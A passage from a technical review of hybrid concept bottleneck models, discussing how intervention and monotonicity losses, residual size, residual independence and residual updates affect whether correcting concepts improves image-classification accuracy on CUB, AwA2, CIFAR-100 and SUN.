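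If the label predictor reads a concept from that concept's unit, the rest of the network only has to supply the other information that predicts the label. If the predictor instead reads the concept from the residual, the network has to estimate the concept for the concept loss, encode it again in the residual, and still supply the other information. The first arrangement is simpler, so training should favour it once corrected concepts count heavily in the loss.

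He offers this as a hypothesis. His most striking evidence comes from an ordinary network trained without a concept loss. To compute the intervention loss, he overwrote 22 units in its second-to-last layer with the true concepts. After training, the network responded to corrections of those units, and the units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although no loss had compared the units with the concepts.

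The result shows that the intervention loss can align units with concepts, but simplicity bias is not the only possible explanation. The intervention loss fits the label predictor's weights to true concept values, so the ordinary label loss then favours units whose own values resemble the true ones.

Copying the concepts into the residual may also be the simpler solution for some tasks. On CIFAR-100, a residual without duplication would encode only a class's position within its superclass. Beaver is the first class among the aquatic mammals and maple is the first among the trees, so the residual might have to give these very different-looking classes the same value. A residual that encodes the whole class can separate them, as the image features already do.

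### Twenty-two concepts and 500 residual units

The main experiment used the incomplete version of CUB, with 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a hybrid CBM 500 residual units and a linear label predictor. Without the intervention loss, correcting concepts did not raise its accuracy. He then tried weights of 1, 5 and 10 for this loss and selected the one with the best accuracy on validation images over the whole course of correction, which was 5 for the hybrid.

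With that weight, the hybrid became highly responsive to corrections. Before any correction, it classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6% for a CBM trained independently on the same concepts. After many corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, so the residual still supplied information that the concepts lacked. The two models estimated the concepts about equally well, with an average AUC of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the CBM.

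He also compared the weights of the two label predictors. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The average was 4.31 of 5 for the hybrid with the intervention loss and 2.01 for the hybrid without it. Two independent CBMs that differed only in their random seed shared 4.45. Two random lists of five from the hybrid's 522 units would share about 0.05 units on average.

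The overlap suggests that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as the CBM does. However, ranking weights individually can miss copies of a concept that are spread over many units. If a concept has a weight of 1 and each of 500 copies has a weight of 0.006, the concept ranks first, but the copies have a combined weight of 3. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its unit. Concept units lie between 0 and 1, while residual units are unbounded, so a small weight on a large residual activation can matter more than a large weight on a concept.

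Adding the loss also made hybrids highly responsive when Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the test on AwA2 with nine concepts, on CUB with all 312 attributes, on a ten-class image set with 143 automatically generated concepts, and on SUN, a set of scenes in 717 classes. SUN has only about 20 images per class, so he also trained versions with 75% dropout on the residual units to stop them from memorising the training images.

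The loss was less helpful for CBMs without a residual. On AwA2, it made a jointly trained CBM more accurate than an independent one before correction, but the first concept corrections lowered that accuracy. A CBM without a residual has to store information that the concepts lack in the concept units, and correcting a unit erases it.

### The effect of residual size

Small residuals may not need the intervention loss. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on the same 22 concepts with a model that updates its residual after each correction. Without the loss, a version with 20 residual units responded to corrections, but a version with 500 units barely did. With the loss, both responded strongly and followed similar curves. All versions estimated the concepts about equally well, so the difference came from how the label predictor used the corrected values.

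The table gives task accuracy for the version with 20 residual units. The stochastic CBM is the same kind of model without a residual.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | CUB, 112 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual, no intervention loss | 64.4% | 70.9% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Residual with intervention loss | 68.2% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 92.8% |

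The loss raised accuracy by almost four points on the incomplete version of CUB and changed it by less than one point elsewhere. With all 22 concepts corrected, the model's accuracy exceeded 90%, compared with 85% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts. Because corrections change this model's residual, part of its responsiveness may come from removing outdated copies of the concepts. These results are therefore weaker evidence about a hybrid whose residual stays fixed.

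### Harm from partial corrections

The intervention loss trains the model for the case in which every concept is correct. Users will usually correct only a few, which can be worse than correcting none.

Suppose the logit for a species is $3\,\text{crown} - 3\,\text{wing} + 1$, so a red crown counts for the species and a red wing counts against it. A photograph shows a bird of that species with both features, but the model misses both. The two mistakes cancel, so the logit is +1 and the answer is right. If a user corrects only the wing, the logit falls to −2 and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the crown as well brings the logit back to +1. The intervention loss depends only on the prediction after both corrections.

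Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often this happens. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB's 312 attributes and trained three hybrids on each set. Each hybrid used fixed image features from CLIP, a large pretrained network, and had 32 residual units and a linear label predictor. For each model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and computed the average log loss on the test images after each correction. They defined harm as the increase in that loss over the uncorrected model's loss.

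| Training | Harm with all 50 corrected | Largest harm on the way | Sequences with harm on the way | Task accuracy | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss only | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% | 0.141 |
| With intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| With intervention and monotonicity losses | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% | 0.146 |

On average, the intervention loss removed the harm once all concepts were correct, but 91.2% of the sequences were still worse than at the start at some point. This percentage overstates the problem because any increase above 0.00000001 counted as harm. The largest increase averaged 0.0054, which lowers the typical probability of the right species by about half a percent of its value.

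Correcting everything helped even less. A harm of −0.0019 means that supplying all 50 true values raised that probability by only about 0.2% of its value. In this experiment, the intervention loss kept corrections from doing harm on average, but they still barely helped.

One likely reason is that Verghese and colleagues used annotations of individual photographs, which are much noisier than the species-wide values in Espinosa Zarlenga's 22-concept task. They also gave the intervention loss a weight of 1, while he chose 5.

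The intervention loss also increased the error of the concept estimates. Its gradient cannot reach those estimates directly, because the loss replaces them with true values. But if the loss makes the label predictor rely more on the concept units, those units receive a larger gradient from the ordinary label loss, which could move them away from their concepts.

### The monotonicity loss

Verghese and colleagues added a loss that penalises every single correction that makes a prediction worse. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

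1. Pick a number from 0 to 49 at random, with equal chances. This is how many concepts count as already corrected.
2. Put the 50 concepts in random order. The already corrected set $S$ consists of the first ones in this order, and the next concept, $i$, is the one to correct now.
3. For each image, compute the label loss $\ell_S$ with the true values for $S$ and estimates for the rest.
4. Correct concept $i$ as well and compute the new loss $\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}$. The residual stays the same.
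5. Take the increase if there is one, and zero otherwise: $\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S)$.
6. Average over the images and over five random choices of $S$ and $i$, multiply by a weight of 100, and add the result to the other losses.

The gradient of this penalty can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept estimates, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by making those estimates worse. In simulations with 5 known concepts, blocking the gradient from reaching the concept estimates avoided a significant rise in concept error.

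For the bird with the red crown and wing, correcting the wing first raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, a penalty of 1.81. Correcting the crown first lowers the loss to 0.02, and then correcting the wing brings it back to 0.31. In this second order, the loss never exceeds that of the uncorrected model, but the last step still adds a penalty of 0.30. The training loss is therefore stricter than the test, which compares each state only with the start.

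On CUB, adding the monotonicity loss cut the share of harmful sequences from 91.2% to 51.4% and the largest harm by 92.6%. Task accuracy stayed near 78%. In the simulations, where Verghese and colleagues could test every order of correction, the monotonicity loss mainly reduced harm partway through a sequence, and the intervention loss mainly reduced harm at the end.

These results do not show that the model makes better use of corrections. A label predictor that ignores the concepts never gets worse when someone corrects them, so its monotonicity loss is zero. The loss can even discourage sensible use of a concept. Suppose a label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a concept is present in 80% of the "yes" cases and 20% of the "no" cases. If a photograph is too blurred for the model to estimate the concept, it gives both labels a probability of 50%. Giving the model the concept's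 true value should then raise the right label's probability to 80% in four cases out of five and lower it to 20% in the fifth, which adds to the loss.

This lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. But the loss rises by 0.92 in a fifth of cases, so the average penalty is 0.18, or 18 after weighting. The weighted penalty exceeds the gain of 0.19, so for such photographs the total loss is lower if the label predictor ignores the correction.

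Adding the monotonicity loss moved the concept error in the table from 0.156 back towards 0.141, the error of the model without either loss. This is consistent with the label predictor relying less on the concept units, but a random-concept test would show whether it did.

### Why did true concepts not suffice in the 2023 benchmark?

Semi-independent training, which Zabounidis and colleagues used in their 2023 benchmark, gives the label predictor the true concepts and the residual. For a hybrid CBM, its label loss is the same as the intervention loss. Yet the benchmark's unregularized hybrid lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-100 when given another image's superclass. If a heavy intervention loss reliably led networks to use the concepts instead of duplicating them in the residual, this model should have depended on its concepts.

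The results conflict partly because the tests differ. Espinosa Zarlenga measured whether accuracy rises with corrections, and by that measure the benchmark's unregularized hybrid was also responsive, since its accuracy rose on both CIFAR-100 and complete CUB. However, such gains can come from cases in which the residual barely favors one class over another. They may also come from training on true concepts, because the benchmark had no hybrid trained on estimated concepts for comparison. None of the later papers reports a random-concept test, so their hybrids might have failed it too.

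The concept sets also differ in how much they help predict the label. A linear classifier can identify 85% of the birds from the 22 concepts of incomplete CUB, while the superclass in CIFAR-100 is enough to classify only 20% of the images. A CIFAR-100 residual therefore has to distinguish all the classes within each superclass, and may need little more information to encode the class completely. But this cannot explain the result on complete CUB, where the concepts alone determine the species.

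The remaining difference in the losses is that Espinosa Zarlenga kept the ordinary label loss on estimated concepts. This seems unlikely to make the label predictor rely more on corrections. When an estimate is wrong, the ordinary loss and the intervention loss train the predictor to give the same label for two different concept values, which it can do by ignoring the concept. But the ordinary loss also lets the concept units pick up extra information about the label, which could make the label predictor rely on them more than it would on units trained only to match their concepts.

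How closely the networks fitted their training images may matter more than any of this. As the first table showed, the intervention loss shifts weight to the concepts only if the residual's copies of them are sometimes wrong during training. CUB has about 24 training photographs per species, few enough for a large network to memorise. Espinosa Zarlenga randomly flipped and cropped his photographs, which makes memorising harder, and on SUN he added dropout for the same reason. One could test this explanation by training hybrids on the same 22 concepts with and without these measures, recording how often the residual is wrong about a concept on the training images, and then checking how each model responds to another bird's concepts.

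## Should the residual be independent of the concepts at all?

The residual doesn't have to be independent of the concepts for corrections to improve the predicted label, since a dependent residual can be harmless if the model updates it after each correction. Independence also doesn't guarantee improvement, because a residual that shares no information with the concepts can still make a correct label wrong when a user corrects a concept. The better argument for independence is about explanation. A residual that repeats the concepts can make them irrelevant to the label, even in a model that is accurate after every correction.

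### Three targets

Training methods for hybrid CBMs have three different targets. Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label, $C$ is the true concepts, $\hat C$ is the model's estimates of them and $R$ is the residual.

- Independence means that the residual holds no information about the concepts: $I(R;C) = 0$.
- Sufficiency means that the residual holds everything about the label that the concepts lack: $I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$.
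- Localisation means that whatever a concept tells about the label comes from that concept's own unit: $I(Y;\hat C_i\mid R,\hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$, where $-i$ stands for all concepts except $i$.

Espinosa Zarlenga introduced sufficiency and localisation in 2026 and calls leakage benign when both hold. The formulas above follow Verghese and colleagues, who adapted his definition to hybrid CBMs with one shared residual.

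CIFAR-100 shows how the targets differ. The table gives each quantity in bits, assuming that the model always estimates the superclass correctly.

| What the residual holds | Shared with the superclass (independence: 0) | Missing information supplied (sufficiency: 2.32) | Added by the superclass unit (localisation: 4.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Position within the superclass | 0 | 2.32 | 4.32 |
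| Entire class | 4.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

Localisation rules out the copy here, just as independence does, because the class determines the superclass. When concepts overlap, however, localisation can allow copying that independence rules out. Suppose any 111 of CUB's 112 concepts are enough to identify the species. Each concept then adds nothing to the other 111, so the right-hand side of the localisation formula is zero for every concept. A residual that encodes the species makes the left-hand side zero as well, so localisation holds exactly even though the residual repeats the whole concept set.

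Decorrelation losses, iterative normalization and the mutual-information penalty target independence, though the first two act only on linear dependence. The intervention loss targets sufficiency. No common regularizer targets localisation directly, because localisation's information terms are probably too hard to estimate for a large residual. Espinosa Zarlenga hopes that simplicity bias will lead the intervention loss to produce localisation as well. Residual dropout and the penalty on reliance act mainly on the label predictor and target none of the three properties.

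Espinosa Zarlenga proves the link between the intervention loss and sufficiency. Once every concept has its true value, the lowest average cross-entropy that any label predictor can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R) = H(Y\mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimising the loss means maximising the second term. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach this minimum and that a correction changes only the concept units. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 2.32 bits without a residual and falls to zero if the residual encodes the position within the superclass. It also falls to zero if the residual encodes the entire class, so the loss doesn't discourage the residual from copying the concepts.

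Independence and sufficiency can also conflict. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images, and the label is "yes" in 90% of the images with the concept and 30% of those without it. A yes-or-no residual that equals the label is sufficient but shares 0.30 bits of information with the concept. A residual that records whether the label differs from the concept is also sufficient and shares only 0.05 bits, because the two differ in 10% of images with the concept and 30% of those without it. No yes-or-no residual computed from the concept and the label alone is both sufficient and fully independent of the concept, so a strict independence penalty would remove some information needed to predict the label.

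### How a correction can make a right answer wrong

Suppose a concept $c$, "dark wing", is present in half of all birds. A second concept $u$, "dark tail", is missing from the concept list but is also the label. The two concepts agree in 90% of birds. The model's estimate $\hat c$ of $c$ is wrong in a random 10% of photographs, but the residual branch can detect $u$ reliably.

Let the residual be $r = u \oplus \hat c$, the exclusive-or of the tail and the estimated wing, which is 1 when the two differ. The label predictor then computes $\hat c \oplus r = u$, so it labels every bird correctly.

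This residual is 1 when either the tail differs from the wing or the estimate is wrong, but not both. Neither event depends on whether the wing is dark, so $r$ is independent of $c$. Because dark and pale wings are equally common, $r$ is also independent of the estimate $\hat c$.

Suppose a bird has a dark wing and a dark tail, but the model estimates the wing as pale. The residual is 1, and the model correctly predicts a dark tail. If a user then corrects the wing to "dark", the residual stays at 1, which now means that the tail differs from a dark wing, so the model predicts a pale tail. The same thing happens with every wrong estimate, so correcting them all lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%.

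Corrections help if the residual instead records whether the tail differs from the true wing, $r = u \oplus c$. Such a residual is possible when poor lighting hides a bird's colours but not the contrast between wing and tail. The model then gets the label wrong whenever its wing estimate is wrong, so correcting the wing raises accuracy from 90% to 100%.

The table compares these two residuals with a third that simply holds the tail colour.

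| Residual | Shared with the concept | Missing information supplied (target 0.47 bits) | Added by the concept unit (target 0.53 bits) | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, $u$ | 0.53 bits | 0.47 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Tail against estimated wing, $u\oplus\hat c$ | 0 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 100% | 90% |
| Tail against true wing, $u\oplus c$ | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% | 100% |

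An independence penalty does not separate the harmful residual from the helpful one, because both are independent of the concept. The concept values that the label predictor receives in training determine which one the network learns. If the predictor receives estimates, as in joint training, the first two residuals both give perfect training accuracy. The penalty rules out the first and leaves the harmful one. In this example, joint training is therefore worse with the penalty than without it.

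If the label predictor receives true concepts, the first and third residuals are the perfect ones, and the penalty leaves the helpful one. The example shows that the success of Zabounidis and colleagues' method depends on semi-independent training as well as on the penalty. They used both in their benchmark, so the example is not an objection to their method.

### Arbitrarily large harm

The harmful residual in the bird example fails both sufficiency and localisation, but meeting both targets would not guarantee that corrections are safe, as Verghese and colleagues proved in October 2026. In their theorem, localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, and correcting the concept still raises the expected loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

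The proof is a construction in four steps:

1. Let the known concept $c$ and the missing concept $u$ be independent fair coins. The label is a number, $y = c + bu$, with $b$ greater than 1.
2. Let the estimate $\hat c$ be wrong with a small probability $p$, and let the residual be $r = \hat c \oplus u$.
3. Let the label predictor be $f(\hat c,r) = \hat c + b(\hat c\oplus r)$. It recovers $u$ exactly, so its only error comes from $\hat c$. That error is 1 with probability $p$, which makes the expected squared loss $p$.
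4. Correct the concept. Wherever the estimate was wrong, the predictor now gets $c$ right but decodes $u$ as its opposite. Its error there is $b$, and the expected squared loss becomes $b^2p$.

For example, with $b = 10$, a case with $c = 1$ and $u = 0$ has the label 1. If the model misses the concept, it predicts 0, which is off by 1. After the concept is corrected, it predicts 11, which is off by 10.

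The sufficiency gap in this construction is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which is 0.08 bits for $p = 0.01$. The harm is $(b^2-1)p$, so even when $p$ is small enough to make the gap tiny, a large enough $b$ makes the harm as large as desired.

The harm is unlimited because the label's scale is unlimited. If the four possible values of $y$ were four classes, accuracy would be $1-p$ before and after the correction, since the model would be wrong in the same cases. More generally, when concept units hold only 0 or 1, correcting a single concept changes nothing in the cases where the estimate was right. Accuracy can therefore fall by at most the concept's error rate, which is what happened in the bird example. This limit offers little protection when users correct many concepts. If each of 22 concepts were wrong in 5% of images, independently of the others, 68%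 of images would contain at least one mistake.

The residual in the theorem is also independent of both the concept and its estimate, so a perfect mutual-information penalty would not rule it out. Verghese and colleagues attribute harm in trained models to combinations of concepts and residual that were absent from the label predictor's training data. In their construction, however, all four combinations of concept and residual are equally common before and after correction. Correction therefore produces no unfamiliar combinations, but the same combination now goes with a different label.

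If the concept has two equally likely values and alone determines the label, the earlier example of a residual that only marks wrong estimates even meets all three targets exactly. The residual has nothing to add to the concept, and the concept unit adds a full bit, as it should. Yet correcting a wrong estimate still makes a correct label prediction wrong.

In all these cases, the label predictor is fitted to the concept estimates. The intervention loss would penalise such a predictor heavily, so the theorem is a reason not to use sufficiency and localisation as a safety check, but a much weaker reason not to train with the loss. If the residual is exactly sufficient and the label predictor is the best possible one for true concepts, correcting all the concepts cannot raise the average cross-entropy, because the corrected model then predicts as well as the input and the true concepts together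 allow. This guarantee does not cover correcting only some of the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-authored the theorem, had said only that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive, not that it is sufficient.

In trained networks, harm grew with the amount of information the concepts lacked. Verghese and colleagues simulated tasks with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. When the hidden concepts' weight in the label rose by one standard deviation, the harm after full correction rose by 0.37 standard deviations. On CUB, it rose by 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in their measure of incompleteness. This fits the idea that problems arise when the residual has to carry a lot of label information, but the experiments did not test whether sufficiency or localisation predicts harm.

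### Updating the residual with the concept

In all of these examples, the user corrects the concept and the residual keeps its old value. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October 2026 and co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, changes the residual as well. For each image, the network outputs the mean and covariance matrix of a joint normal distribution over the logits of all concept and residual units. The model draws logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, and samples a 0 or 1 for each unit. A linear label predictor computes the label from these values.

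When a user marks a concept as present, the model sets its logit to a high value, based on the 95th percentile of the probabilities it predicted for that concept on the training images. For an absent concept it uses the 5th percentile. It then works out what the new value implies for the residual. With one concept and one residual unit, the residual's new average and variance are

$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(z_c - \mu_c), \qquad \sigma_r'^2 = \sigma_r^2 - \frac{\sigma_{cr}^2}{\sigma_c^2},$$

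where $z_c$ is the corrected logit, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the old averages, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{cr}$ the covariance. With several concepts, matrices take the place of the fractions.

Suppose the concept's logit and the residual's logit each have an average of −1 and a variance of 2, their covariance is 1.6, and the correction sets the concept's logit to +2. This raises the concept's logit by 3, so the residual's average logit rises by $(1.6/2) \times 3 = 2.4$, from −1 to +1.4, and its variance falls from 2 to 0.72. At these averages, the residual unit's probability of being 1 rises from 27% to 80%.

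If the covariance were 0, the residual would stay at −1. If it were 2, the residual would be a perfect copy and would move to +2 along with the concept. The three copies that blocked a correction in the earlier example would then move with the corrected concept, and the label would change. Duplication is harmless in that case, but the copies are useless. The paper therefore recommends a residual that is neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them.

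This recommendation conflicts with the independence penalties less than it seems to, because the update uses the covariance within a single image, whereas the penalties act on dependence across images. The two are related by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c,r\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu_c(x),\mu_r(x)\big).$$

The harmful residual from the bird example has no covariance with the concept across images. Within one image, however, it depends on the estimate completely. If the tail is pale, $u\oplus\hat c$ equals the estimate, and if the tail is dark, it is the opposite. The covariance is positive for pale tails and negative for dark ones, and the two cancel on average. A model that knew the covariance for each image would flip the residual whenever a user flipped the concept, and the label would stay right. (It would need a label predictor with hidden layers.)

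Conversely, a residual may copy the concepts across images because its averages rise and fall with theirs, yet have almost no covariance with them within any one image. Correcting a concept then leaves the residual's copy of it unchanged. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests that future work encourage stronger covariance between the concepts and the residual.

The residual helps when concepts are missing, raising task accuracy from 49.0% to 68.2% on incomplete CUB and from 68.4% to 91.8% on incomplete AwA2. An ordinary network scored 64.8% and 92.5% on the two tasks. A linear classifier given the nine true concepts of incomplete AwA2 reached only 76.2%, so the residual must supply information that those concepts lack.

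It is less clear whether updating the residual helps, because none of the comparison models has the same residual with the update switched off. The test with 500 residual units suggests that the update alone is not enough, since accuracy stayed almost flat when concepts were corrected unless training included the intervention loss. Perhaps the covariance within images was too weak to carry corrections reliably into the residual's copies of the concepts, or the label predictor relied on residual units that the update barely changed.

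Updates can also spread errors. On both versions of AwA2, the first corrections slightly worsened the concept estimates overall before further corrections improved them. The method also becomes computationally demanding for large residuals, because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the total number of concepts and residual units. With 22 concepts and 20 residual units, the matrix has 903 distinct entries per image, and with 500 residual units it has 136,503.

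### What independence protects

Zabounidis and colleagues want the residual to be independent so that people can tell what information the network is using. Accuracy after correction does not measure this. In the bird example, the model whose residual holds the tail colour and the one whose residual compares the tail with the true wing both reach 100% accuracy after correction. But the first model's prediction does not depend on the wing colour entered, so if the tester enters another bird's wing colour, it still scores 100%, while the second model falls to 50%, which is chance. A user who takes the displayed wing colour as a reason for the first model's prediction would be mistaken.

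Independence provides a guarantee against this kind of redundancy. For any residual,

$$I(Y;C\mid R) = I(Y;C) + I(C;R\mid Y) - I(C;R).$$

If the last term is zero, the concepts provide at least as much information about the label when the residual is known as they do alone. A copy can reduce this conditional information to zero, as the tail colour does in the example.

The guarantee is limited because an independent residual can still reverse what a concept means for the label. With the residual that compares tail and true wing, a dark wing indicates a dark tail in 90% of birds and a pale tail in the other 10%, and an unnamed unit determines which. An independent residual can also determine most of the label by itself. Debot and Marra therefore argue that independence does not make a prediction interpretable. They call a prediction interpretable only if it comes entirely from units whose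 meaning people have fixed in advance.

They also describe a design in which requiring independence would greatly reduce accuracy. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a set of logic rules, and its side channel selects which rule to apply to the concepts. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The side channel can select "yes if the second concept is absent" for images with the first concept, and "yes if the second concept is present" for all others. The model then always predicts the right label, but the selection duplicates the first concept. If the selection had to be independent of the concepts, the model would be right only half the time.

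However, this example also shows a drawback of the duplication. Neither rule includes the first concept, so correcting it can change the label only if the model also selects a new rule. A user can't tell from the displayed rule that the first concept mattered.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics of leakage rarely define interpretability, so their claims can't be tested. He adds that when concepts are incomplete, no model's predictions can be fully explained by them, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model. He also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy over interpretability.

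This answer is good where the residual supplies what the concepts lack, because a CBM without a residual would have the same gap in its explanation and be less accurate. It is weaker for copies, which hide part of the reasoning that the concepts could have explained. The complaint about copies can also be tested, either with the random-concept test or with Debot and Marra's independence score, which is the share of predictions that stay the same when a fixed value replaces the residual. With the residual fixed at 0 in the bird example, the score is 50% for the model that reads the tail colour from its residual and 90% for the one that compares the tail with the true wing.
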